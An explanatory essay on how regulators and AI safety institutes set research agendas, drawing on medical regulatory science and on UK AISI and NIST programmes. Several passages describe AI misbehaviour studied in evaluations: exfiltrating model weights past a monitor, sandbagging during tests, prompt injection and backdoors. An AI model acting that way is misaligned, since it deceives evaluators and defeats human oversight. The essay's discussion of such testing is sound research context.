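# Research agendas set by regulators and safety institutes, and whether they shape safety science

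## What a regulator's research agenda is and how to judge one

A research agenda is a published list of questions that a body wants researchers to answer, whether or not it funds the work. Universities, charities and governments all write them. In AI safety, the government lists come from research funders, standards bodies and safety institutes, which study and test advanced AI but usually cannot license or fine anyone. Older fields such as medicine also have regulators with the legal power to keep a product off the market.

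In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, signed a joint research agreement with a US government centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses.

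Officials named the topic, and government experts also informed the test's scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* by Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag (2026). This makes the research *demand-driven*, meaning that the people who need the answer set the question. In *investigator-led* research, the scientist picks the question and other scientists judge whether it was worth asking.

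In medicine, work of the first kind has an older name, regulatory science. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and devices before companies may sell them, defines it on its *Science and Research Special Topics* page as the development of new tools, standards and approaches for assessing the products the agency regulates. Scholars use the term more loosely, for any science that officials rely on when they make rules. Sheila Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, compared it with ordinary research science. Academic researchers publish papers, work without a fixed end date and answer to their peers, while regulatory scientists work to statutory timetables, produce analyses that often stay unpublished, and answer to Congress, the courts and the press. An academic with weak evidence can wait for more data, but an agency has to accept the evidence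 or reject it. Jasanoff called the two categories ideal types that real science seldom fits neatly. Nerlich (2014) reports that Jasanoff adopted the label in a 1990 book to draw this contrast, though Mark Rushefsky had already used it in a 1986 book on cancer policy.

### What each body can do to those who ignore it

The FDA can refuse a product or restrict one already in use. For example, it banned sulfites, which stop food from discolouring, from some foods after reports of deadly allergic reactions. A drug company that learns the FDA wants better evidence of liver damage has a commercial reason to pay attention, because it can't sell a drug without evidence in a form the agency accepts.

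The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has no such hold. It writes standards, and its AI centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, set up to develop "testing, evaluations and guidelines" (NIST, 2024). These standards and guidelines matter when others adopt them, for instance when a government buyer writes one into a contract. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds fixed-term programmes and prize contests. Its influence comes mostly from this funding, so it is strong while the money lasts and uncertain afterwards.

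The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. It has £66 million a year, more than £15 million in grant funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It also tests leading models before release, by agreement with their developers. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, announces agreements with both the US and UK bodies to test the company's models. AISI can therefore support its research priorities, which range from cyber attacks to human influence, with money and access, but it cannot threaten enforcement.

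These differences affect who follows an agenda and why. In Jasanoff's comparison, the incentive in regulatory science is compliance with the law, and in research science it is professional recognition. A body without legal force has to rely on recognition, or on grants, computing time and access to models that outsiders cannot otherwise study. These may be enough to influence academics, who need all of them, but they influence a large AI company less because it doesn't need them.

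Legal power also exposes an agency to pressure, though. Jasanoff also observed that the stakes in regulatory science are so high that interest groups press for whichever reading of the facts suits them. An agency that can block a product gets attention, much of it from people with a financial stake in the answer.

### From a question to a decision

A research agenda improves safety only if its questions lead to funded work, the work produces a measure, the measure leads to a standard, and the standard changes someone's decision. Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

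A question on a research agenda may be one that science cannot answer. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. In one of his examples, high-dose experiments suggested that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters then accepted, would raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Confirming that directly at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice, and even 60 per cent confidence would take 195 million. A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters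 for anyone writing an agenda, because money can help only with the second kind.

It is harder to notice when funding fails to change research. Researchers are good at describing their existing work in a funder's terms, and a grant for work they would have done anyway doesn't change what they study. At a later stage, the work may produce a measure of the wrong thing.

Even a sound measure may not settle what a standard should be. The National Academies' *Uncertainty*, an introduction to essays on regulating with incomplete evidence, describes Ronald Bayer's history of the US workplace limit for airborne lead. Scientists disagreed over incomplete data in ways that seemed to follow their values. Bayer concluded that political claims about fairness decide the outcome in such cases.

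The last link failed in the case of the artificial sweetener aspartame. The FDA convened three scientists as a board of inquiry, and other scientists testified and did all the questioning. By Jasanoff's account, the board was fairly good at identifying where the experts disagreed. It concluded that only more testing could show whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overrode the board and approved aspartame for certain tabletop uses without waiting for those tests.

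### Three tests

An agenda's own output, such as papers and workshops, says little about whether the chain held. Three tests do better.

1. **Did researchers change what they did?** The comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have worked on had the agenda not existed. A count of papers that cite the agenda does not supply it.
2. **Did a standard result that others use?** A test that only the commissioning body runs may be a fine tool, but it has not become a standard. Use by a rival company, a foreign agency or a buyer is better evidence.
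3. **Does the measured property track harm?** When the score improves, fewer people should get hurt, or there should at least be good reason to expect it.

An agenda can pass the first two tests and fail the third, which is arguably the worst outcome. A popular standard with no connection to harm draws in talented people for years and reassures everyone else, while an agenda that everyone ignores wastes only a little public money.

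### How a good score can stop meaning anything

The third test depends on two ideas. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Suppose an agency wants to know how often AI models refuse harmful requests. It writes a test made up of plain requests, in which the user openly states the harmful aim. In real use, only one harmful request in five is plain, and in the other four the user disguises the aim. The figures in this example are invented.

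| Model | Refuses plain requests (the test score) | Refuses disguised requests | Refuses harmful requests overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| B after retraining | 95% | 60% | 67% |

The overall figure is one fifth of the first column plus four fifths of the second. The test works well for the original three models. It ranks them correctly, and a model that scores ten points higher also provides ten points more real protection. An agency that checked its test at this stage would find nothing wrong.

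Then the agency announces that scores will have consequences, and B's developer trains the model on plain requests. Its score rises by 25 points, but real protection rises by only 5. B now scores 95 to C's 80, although C is still the safer model. The test always had weak construct validity because it sampled only one kind of request, but this did no damage until somebody had a reason to exploit it. A validation study done before the scores mattered is therefore poor evidence about the same test afterwards.

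Keeping test questions from the developers whose models are being tested solves part of this problem, because it stops them from training on the exact questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that it was key for DualChem's data to be held out in this way. Held-out data would not have helped the agency in the example, since new plain requests would still include no disguised ones.

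A test can also fail to measure what it is meant to, even when nobody is gaming it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advised NIST that designers of safety evaluations should first decide what to measure, and it distinguished tests of the model itself from tests of how users interact with it. In biology, the two kinds of test can give very different impressions of risk. Language models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could teach novices dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 per cent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

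That result calls for some caution. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages come to roughly four people against five, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The models also date from mid-2025. Still, a reader of the written scores alone would have expected a clear advantage for the group with AI, and the trial did not find one.

### Should the people who need the answer choose the question?

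One argument for demand-driven research is that officials see problems researchers may miss. In its strategic plan for regulatory science, the FDA (2011) acknowledged under toxicology, the first of eight priority areas, that nobody knew how accurately many standard safety tests predict harm in people. Rare reactions kept turning up in clinical trials or after approval. One reason the agency gave is that laboratories often run safety tests on normal, healthy systems, while patients have diseases and differ in their genes. A university toxicologist knows her own assay well, but the agency sees the products that passed every assay and later hurt people. Checking an old test against years of injury reports is also dull work that seldom makes an academic career, so it may not happen unless somebody asks for it.

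Weinberg supplies a second argument, perhaps unintentionally. He counted setting priorities within science among his trans-scientific questions, because it depends on what people value and no experiment can settle it. If he was right, scientists have no special authority over which safety questions come first, and a public body has at least as good a claim to choose. Scale AI likewise urges the government to start "defining what it needs to know" about AI and to commission the tests early, though Scale has a commercial interest because it builds such tests.

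One worry, however, is that officials ask for what they can count, because their job pushes them to. Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, described a "regulator's dilemma" in which the law requires an agency to regulate even where science can hardly help. Los Angeles smog was manageable because its source was known and controllable. Science can hardly determine how much cancer comes from a tenth of natural background radiation, but the agency must act on that question anyway. Todt, Rodríguez Alcázar and Luján (2010), in *Practical Values and Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision-making*, observe that regulators have responded by adopting special methods that generate data they can base decisions on. Jasanoff's criteria for acceptable regulatory evidence include conformity to approved protocols and legal tests of sufficiency, which a repeatable number meets more easily than an account of what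 nobody knows.

This substitution is easy to make in AI. An agency can count how many dangerous questions a model refuses, but the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe looks more like Weinberg's other example, the chance of a reactor accident. He wrote that measuring that probability directly would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Calculating it from the reliability of the parts is also uncertain, because no one can prove that the list of possible failures is complete.

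A safety institute's lack of legal power could be an advantage here. The FDA has to rule on the products submitted to it, but an institute that grants no licences can, in principle, leave a hard question open for years and keep paying people to work on it. Ministers who want visible results may not allow that.

Weinberg's remedy was to let scientists answer every question they can, then pass the rest to politics or to a formal hearing between opposing sides. Jasanoff doubted that the questions divide so cleanly. She thought the aspartame board had little influence because it separated the science too strictly from the decision, and she compared it with the panel that had advised the FDA on sulfites. That panel first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, it instead recommended banning sulfites from some foods, including fresh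 produce on salad bars, and the FDA agreed. The comparison favours agendas that officials, researchers and the people affected work out together, but two cases chosen as illustrations are weak evidence. Jasanoff judged the sulfite panel a success because the ban met no serious opposition, which shows that people accepted the ban but not how many allergic reactions it prevented.

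## Choosing the research questions

A body drawing up a research agenda can start from the harms it fears, the decisions it has to make, or what outsiders tell it. Most agendas combine these starting points, but one usually dominates and affects which questions are left out.

### Working back from risks

UK AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* gives three criteria for choosing what to study. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced systems make particularly worse, and solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

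AISI used these criteria to choose six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Dual-use science means scientific ability with both beneficial and harmful applications. Societal resilience covers the effects of wide deployment, such as overreliance on AI or unstable markets. Human influence covers manipulation and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots.

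To work back from a risk, researchers start with how the harm could happen and derive something they can test. For cyber risks, AISI and the security services first identify attacks that could do significant harm. They define the skills a model would need to assist with each attack, and AISI then writes tasks that test those skills, up to roughly the level of a human expert. By May 2025, AISI had more than 80 such automated tests.

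For autonomous systems, AISI borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. An engineer writes an accident at the top of a page, lists the failures that could cause it underneath, then does the same for each failure. AISI similarly breaks dangerous abilities into smaller ones. Its breakdown of how an AI system might copy itself across the internet led to 50 test tasks. In one of them, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model detecting it.

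Two measurement programmes serve all the domains. Science of Evaluations checks whether tests support the claims people make from them, including AISI's own. Capabilities Post-Training tries to get the best performance from a model, since a model that fails a task only because it lacks good tools or prompts will look safer than it is.

UK AISI also studies remedies. One area is alignment, the problem of building AI systems that don't try to cause harm. Its researchers sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and look for steps that lack evidence. The alignment team expects that many of these gaps can become well-defined problems within existing academic fields, and the institute later funded such work through a grant programme called the Alignment Project.

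The agenda lists three ways for AISI's research to have an impact. AISI briefs the UK and other governments, works with partners to turn its findings into standards and protocols, and works with AI companies as an independent tester, reporting weaknesses and suggesting fixes.

Starting from risks allows researchers to study problems that nobody has to rule on yet. For example, AISI plans tests for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately hides an ability during an evaluation. AISI describes three versions, including one where the model misbehaves only after the date when testing would have ended. A regulator that waited for a developer to submit such a model for approval would start this research too late.

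The method depends on somebody imagining the right accident, though, and as Weinberg argued about reactors, nobody can prove that a list of possible failures is complete. The criteria also give common but undramatic harms lower priority. AISI has left some room for these by planning to study whether people who take health, relationship or career advice from AI end up better or worse off. Another weakness is that most of the routes to impact specify an audience but not a decision, and a briefing can reach the right official without changing anything.

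AISI also states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it leaves out the details of its dual-use science. It has good reason to, since a precise list of the skills that weapon-makers lack would help them. But an outside biologist cannot tell whether AISI has overlooked a question or is already working on it in private, so the agenda can hardly direct outside research in this domain.

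### Working back from decisions

A regulator can also draw research questions from the decisions it struggles to make. In 2004 the FDA launched the Critical Path Initiative in response to what it called a "pipeline problem", the slow flow of new drugs and devices to patients. It opened a public docket and asked which scientific and technical hurdles were causing major delays in development.

FDA published its *Critical Path Opportunities Report & List* two years later, in 2006. The list had 76 projects and drew on outreach to patient groups, drug companies, academics and other agencies, according to FDA's *Critical Path Opportunities Initiated During 2006*. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Outlines Critical Path Opportunities* (2006) reports that projects on biomarkers, measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effect, were at the top of the list.

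Some of the projects were very specific. Scrip's *Critical Path opportunities list* mentions surrogate outcomes for trials of drug-eluting stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. Scanning the artery gives an answer sooner than waiting years for heart attacks. The FDA has to decide whether to accept the quicker measure when a company applies for approval, so a researcher who studies this knows who needs the answer and what they would do with it. Few questions on AISI's agenda are as clear about who would use the answer and how.

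The list of 76 projects didn't bind anyone. FDA warned that it was not a checklist and that activities could be added or dropped. According to FDAnews (2006), the agency planned in March 2006 to cut the list to a few projects that it would carry out. But by December it was listing more than 40 collaborations and research activities launched that year. Congress first funded the initiative directly in 2008, according to FDA's *Critical Path Initiative 2009*.

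Choosing research questions based on the decisions they would inform tends to miss harms that are not delaying any decision. The FDA asked what was slowing product development and chose projects it thought would make development more efficient, predictable and productive. Some of those projects also improve safety. For example, a better biomarker can reveal liver damage early. But a company has no reason to report a test as an obstacle once its product has passed, even if the test was a poor one.

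The FDA's 2011 strategic plan partly corrected this. Its eight priority areas were toxicology, clinical evaluation and personalised medicine, manufacturing, emerging technologies, data, food safety, medical countermeasures against health and security threats, and social and behavioural science. According to the FDA's *Science Priority Areas*, the agency added a ninth, the global product safety net, in 2013.

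The areas are much broader than the 76 projects, but the plan breaks them down. Under toxicology, FDA named three needs and divided them into 14 tasks. One task was to evaluate the sensitivity and specificity of animal models and cell-based tests, meaning how often they flag a product that is dangerous to people and how often they clear one that isn't. FDA would probably not have arrived at this question, which is about whether it can trust its existing evidence, by listing development delays.

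The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, relies more on others to fund the research. Its *Regulatory Science Research Needs* (2021) lists about a hundred topics that EMA hoped researchers and funders would take up, grouped under medicines development, evidence for evaluations, patients' access, and emerging threats and shortages. EMA suggested that the findings of those who took part would reach regulatory practice, which may appeal to academics who want to influence medicine, even without a grant.

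In November 2024 EMA published a new version of its list, *Regulatory Science Research Needs*, along with a proposal for a European research platform (Al-Faruque, 2024, *EMA proposes research on challenging regulatory topics, new research platform*). The list is meant to help funders scope their calls for proposals, and EMA plans to update it as new topics arise. This approach suits an agency that knows which evidence it lacks and wants others to pay for it. But the agency gives up some control, because funders can pick the fashionable topics and leave the dull ones, and the FDA's toxicology plan suggests that the dull ones may matter most.

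### Asking outsiders

Officials can also ask people outside government what to study. CAISSI, then under an earlier name, did so in January 2026 with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little supervision, for example by running code or sending email. The centre asked about threats specific to the AI model inside the agent. These include *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page the agent reads; backdoors; and models that pursue the wrong aims without any attacker involved.

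NIST ruled out comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a topic within the first domain on AISI's list. It also told respondents with limited time which nine questions to answer first. Question 5(c), on where research should focus, was not among them.

That ranking seems to have influenced the replies. In *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, catalogued which questions each respondent addressed. They list lettered sub-questions for 39 filings, of which 30 addressed 2(a), a priority question about technical controls, and 14 addressed 5(c). The document-signing company Docusign answered the nine priority questions and no other lettered ones. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* also prioritized the questions NIST had ranked highest.

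The counts don't prove that the ranking caused the gap. A company that sells security controls would want to discuss them anyway, and some respondents who answered the fifth topic as a whole may have covered research. But officials who later read the replies as outsiders' priorities would be partly mistaken, because the replies also reflect the officials' own priorities.

NIST received over 80 substantive comments. The ones Wallsten and Oh Lam list came mostly from technology companies, consultancies and trade associations, with a handful from universities. The respondents widely agreed that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one, that indirect prompt injection was the main threat, and that a model's own refusals were not enough protection. Several companies wanted agents to carry verifiable digital identities, and some proposed their own designs as the foundation.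 Wallsten and Oh Lam doubted that any single firm could capture the process, because the respondents sell products at many different layers, but warned that the firm whose design NIST chose would gain a lasting advantage.

Asking outsiders is useful because they sometimes answer questions that officials did not ask. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) presented findings on reliability, although the request was about security. It argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a standard that today's agents do not reach. This was arguably one of the more useful replies, because an agent that deletes a database by mistake does much the same damage as one that an attacker has tricked into deleting it. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks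 for academic computing researchers, asked for investment in guardrails that can withstand attack.

NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, is less about research. According to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help firms share information and promote standards. These are sensible requests from organisations that have to deploy agents this year, but they do not give scientists questions to study.

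NIST's cybersecurity centre ran a separate consultation on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked how organisations use agents, what new problems agents bring, and which standards and technologies people rely on. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Both consultations contributed to the agency's wider programme of agent standards and research, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

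This consultation led to further work fairly quickly. NIST released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. By October 2026, eight months after the concept paper, it had published design principles for agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Consultation tends to miss people who don't write in. No group representing ordinary consumers appears among the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list, though they list only a selection. By contrast, the FDA's sulfite panel heard consumer groups at a public meeting before it changed its advice. A written docket on agent security favours organisations with staff to read it, and people who have lost money through an agent's mistake are unlikely to be following the *Federal Register*.

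### Turning a worry into a question

However a concern gets onto the agenda, someone has to turn it into a question that a research team can answer. For example, officials may worry that AI will help criminals. UK AISI has worked on this problem and describes its methods in enough detail for readers to follow how it narrowed the concern to a research question.

Criminals already have the internet, so officials need to ask whether an advanced model gives criminals more technical help than they could find online. This question is much better than the original worry, but it leaves out crimes in which AI adds volume instead of knowledge. For example, a fraudster who already knows how to write a scam email gains a lot from a model that writes 10,000 of them.

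Measuring how much a model helps beyond what people can find on the internet requires human volunteers, which is slow. Testing whether the model helps when someone requests technical assistance with a crime is quicker, and AISI's early tests measured this kind of compliance. This measure leaves out the comparison with the internet, so it counts advice the same whether or not people could find it with a search engine.

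AISI and government partners then wrote requests covering selected types of crime. Some were openly harmful, such as a request for help embezzling from an employer without auditors noticing, and others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded or repeated the requests to build a larger set. The tests didn't cover crimes outside the selected types. Each test was also a single text message, so the tests didn't cover criminals who keep pressing the model or who want a cloned voice.

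Rewording can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a team writes 100 requests and words each one in ten ways. With 1,000 independent answers, the margin of error on a compliance rate near 50 per cent would be about three percentage points. But if the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a request, the team has only 100 independent answers, and the margin is about ten points.

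AISI used a language model to grade the answers as refusals, unsubstantial answers or substantial ones. This makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but a "substantial" answer need not be correct. A long, confident plan for embezzlement could still be graded substantial even if it would quickly fail.

The research team can now answer a precise question: "In what share of these requests does the model give a substantial answer?" A regulator still can't use the result without a rule that ties it to an obligation, such as "If the share is above 5 per cent, the developer must improve the model's refusals before release." (The 5 per cent is invented.) This rule treats 6 per cent and 60 per cent the same. A model that refuses every request, including an auditor's question about how embezzlement works, would also pass, so a sensible rule would limit wrongly refused requests too.

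The narrowed question covers only a small part of the original worry. UK AISI acknowledged much of this gap, noting that its tests so far covered only text, single requests and whether the model complied. It planned studies that would compare the help AI gives on longer tasks with what people manage using internet search, and grade the results against a rubric developed by subject experts. These would restore the missing comparison, although volunteers in a study are not criminals and such studies may take longer than a developer is willing to delay a release. A good agenda would state beside each question what was left out in narrowing it, so that nobody later mistakes a low compliance rate for proof that AI doesn't help criminals.

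### Signs of a bad list

One sign of a poorly chosen research question is that no decision depends on the answer. In 2020 an FDA committee surveyed the agency's working groups, councils and research teams and compiled their work into a report on focus areas for regulatory science. In the 2022 edition, FDA cautioned that the listed research would not necessarily play a role in regulatory decisions, and that research left off the list was no less important. That is honest, but the list works better as a catalogue than as an agenda because it sets no priorities and commits nobody to anything.

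This criticism applies more to a regulator than to a safety institute. AISI's theoretical work on alignment doesn't inform any decision today, but dropping it for that reason would be a mistake. It is still fair to ask what someone would do differently if the research succeeded. If nobody at the institute can say, the research question probably needs more work.

Another warning sign is a question that seems to have been chosen because a test or tool for it already exists. AISI proposes to track AI's capacity for deception partly by checking for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe. This is convenient to measure because psychologists have had tests for it for decades. But good teaching requires theory of mind as much as deception does, so a rising score may be weak evidence about deception.

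An existing tool can also limit a question's scope, as in NIST's identity project. The project starts from standards that organisations already use to manage their own staff and software, and it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Those agents look like the harder and more dangerous case. NIST may take them up later, and starting with the manageable part is reasonable as long as the rest stays on its agenda.

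The last sign is a research area so broad that any project fits. The FDA's fourth priority in 2011 was to ensure its readiness to evaluate innovative emerging technologies, which seems to exclude no new medical technology. The six Critical Path topics, which included better evaluation tools and streamlined clinical trials, were also too broad. The FDA reported that all but a few of the more than 50 projects that received Critical Path support in 2008 were directly linked to one of the topics. That could mean the list had redirected a great deal of research, or that almost anything the agency's scientists wanted to do already matched it. An agency can check for this problem before publishing a list by looking for a respectable project that the list would exclude.

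## Paying researchers to change direction

A government body that has chosen its research questions needs people to work on them. The researchers who could do so usually already have projects, equipment and a reputation in another area. Evidence from medicine suggests that getting researchers to change direction is expensive, so a small funder does better to look for people whose work is already close to its questions.

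### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much extra money it takes to get scientists to change topic. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of health research. The NIH gives most of its money to scientists who propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which name the research it wants and set money aside for it.

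NIH staff told Myers that they wrote these calls partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants, and partly because Congress asked for research on particular subjects. Both reasons often applied to the same call. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress requested work on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call covering many dangerous microbes.

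To measure how far a scientist would have to change direction, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications. The method comes from a program that finds related articles in PubMed, the US database of medical papers. It gives each topic in a document the weight λ × √(1/f), where f is how often the topic occurs across all documents and λ rises with how often it occurs in this one. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all topics, of the product of their weights. The rarity term enters twice, once per document, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. Rare topics count for more because two papers that keep mentioning the same obscure virus are more likely to be related than two that both mention cells.

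Myers then looked at who applied. With roughly 140,000 potential applicants, there were over 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and about one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers modelled each decision using the similarity score, the money on offer and the expected competition, since a generous call attracts rivals, which puts people off. To estimate how many rivals each scientist would expect, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying to a call and added up the predictions. In one version of the model, leaving out this estimate made the effect of money look about 40 per cent smaller.

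Familiarity still had a much larger effect than money. In the same version, raising similarity by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) increased the chance of applying by 0.175 percentage points, compared with 0.041 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in money. Most of the response came from people who were very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

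Comparing the two effects gives the price of moving researchers a given distance. The abstract of an earlier draft by Myers, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of moving by one standard deviation at four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change in direction. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If the next project used the same species, testing a dengue vaccine would be unusually similar, and testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus would be of average similarity. The estimate implies that this scientist would want four times as much expected funding to choose the immunodeficiency vaccine over the dengue one.

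### What a small funder can afford

AISI's Alignment Project had £27 million for its first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's £5.6 million contribution as $7.5 million, and at that rate the round was worth about $36 million. At Myers's price, this would cover the extra payment for 12 scientists over three years and leave nothing for the ordinary costs of their research.

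That is probably too pessimistic. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, whereas a mathematician needs little besides time and perhaps some computing. The NIH also aims many of its funding calls at neglected areas, so part of the price may reflect how little scientists like those topics. But a safety institute that asks for neglected work could face the same reluctance.

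A funder can focus on the scientists most willing to change direction and doesn't have to persuade the average one. The most willing 1% of 140,000 people is 1,400, and a small programme needs only a few dozen of them. The funder can search for researchers whose work is already close to its question. It can also restate the question in terms researchers use every day, which brings it closer to their work and costs almost nothing.

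Targeted calls may still be worth their high price. In the published version, Myers found that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists take up these grants. The earlier draft had found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. Both findings are based on publications, however, and a scientist can publish a great deal without filling the gap the NIH had in mind.

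The change may not last, either. ACSH, a US science advocacy group, reported in its summary of the draft that many researchers returned to their earlier interests once the award ended. If that is right, a single round of grants redirects many researchers for only a few years, and a funder that wants a lasting field has to keep paying or hope that some of them come to prefer the new topic.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

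AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. AISI asked for research on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on designing systems that don't attempt them.

UK AISI sorted the questions in *Our priority research areas* by academic discipline and suggested that readers skip to their own. A specialist in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, could therefore find a familiar kind of problem without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety. AISI also accepted proposals on problems it had not listed, and pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

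UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers 11 areas, ranging from cryptography and game theory to cognitive science. AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrated. This is much truer of complexity theory than of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which many safety researchers already worked on. AISI also acknowledged that some areas had more detailed questions, largely because its staff and collaborators had worked on them. Researchers new to alignment got precise problems to solve in those areas, but had to work out more of the connection to alignment themselves in the others.

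Applicants had six weeks to send an expression of interest, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. They could write up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and practical use, and on whether the team seemed able to deliver.

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. An expert panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. AISI planned to notify applicants three to five weeks after submission.

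UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications (at most 13 per cent) and funded 60 of those (59 per cent). Overall, it funded about 7.5 per cent of applications.

Reviewers therefore decided most cases from the short form, and AISI's timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. At 15 minutes per form, reading every application once would take 200 hours. A team could manage that, but it would have little time to judge an unfamiliar idea from, say, cognitive science. Reviewers in a hurry might favour names and methods they know, which would work against the programme's aim of attracting newcomers.

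UK AISI stated in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. The average is approximate because both totals are minimums and because AISI first described the £27 million as available funding.

The average grant totals about $600,000, less than Myers's extra payment for a single year. Unless AI researchers and theorists will change direction for much less money than biologists, most winners probably did not change direction much.

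### New research or new labels

UK AISI described three of the projects in some detail to show the range of the portfolio. The funder chose these examples, so they are not a random sample, but they are useful to compare because they differ in how far they depart from earlier work.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. LawZero exists to do this kind of work, so although the grant may have let it do more, or do it sooner, it's hard to see whose research direction the money changed.

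The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are a better example of redirection. They specialise in mechanism and information design, the study of how rules and information affect what people do. With their colleagues, they plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", in which developers decide what a system remembers and forgets. Employers cannot make employees forget things, so economists have had little reason to study this. Bergemann and Morris are applying their existing methods to a new problem, as a list arranged by discipline ought to encourage.

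Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford fall somewhere in between. They are studying Energy Conserving Descent, a training method that Silverstein had developed with G. Bruno De Luca. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's training methods will reach. The new method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict. The researchers will test it at a larger scale and see whether changing part of the model speeds up training and improves performance. Someone with no interest in safety might run the same tests, but Silverstein and Ganguli will also examine whether developers can use the method to steer training away from simpler, misaligned solutions. AISI's call may well have prompted that part.

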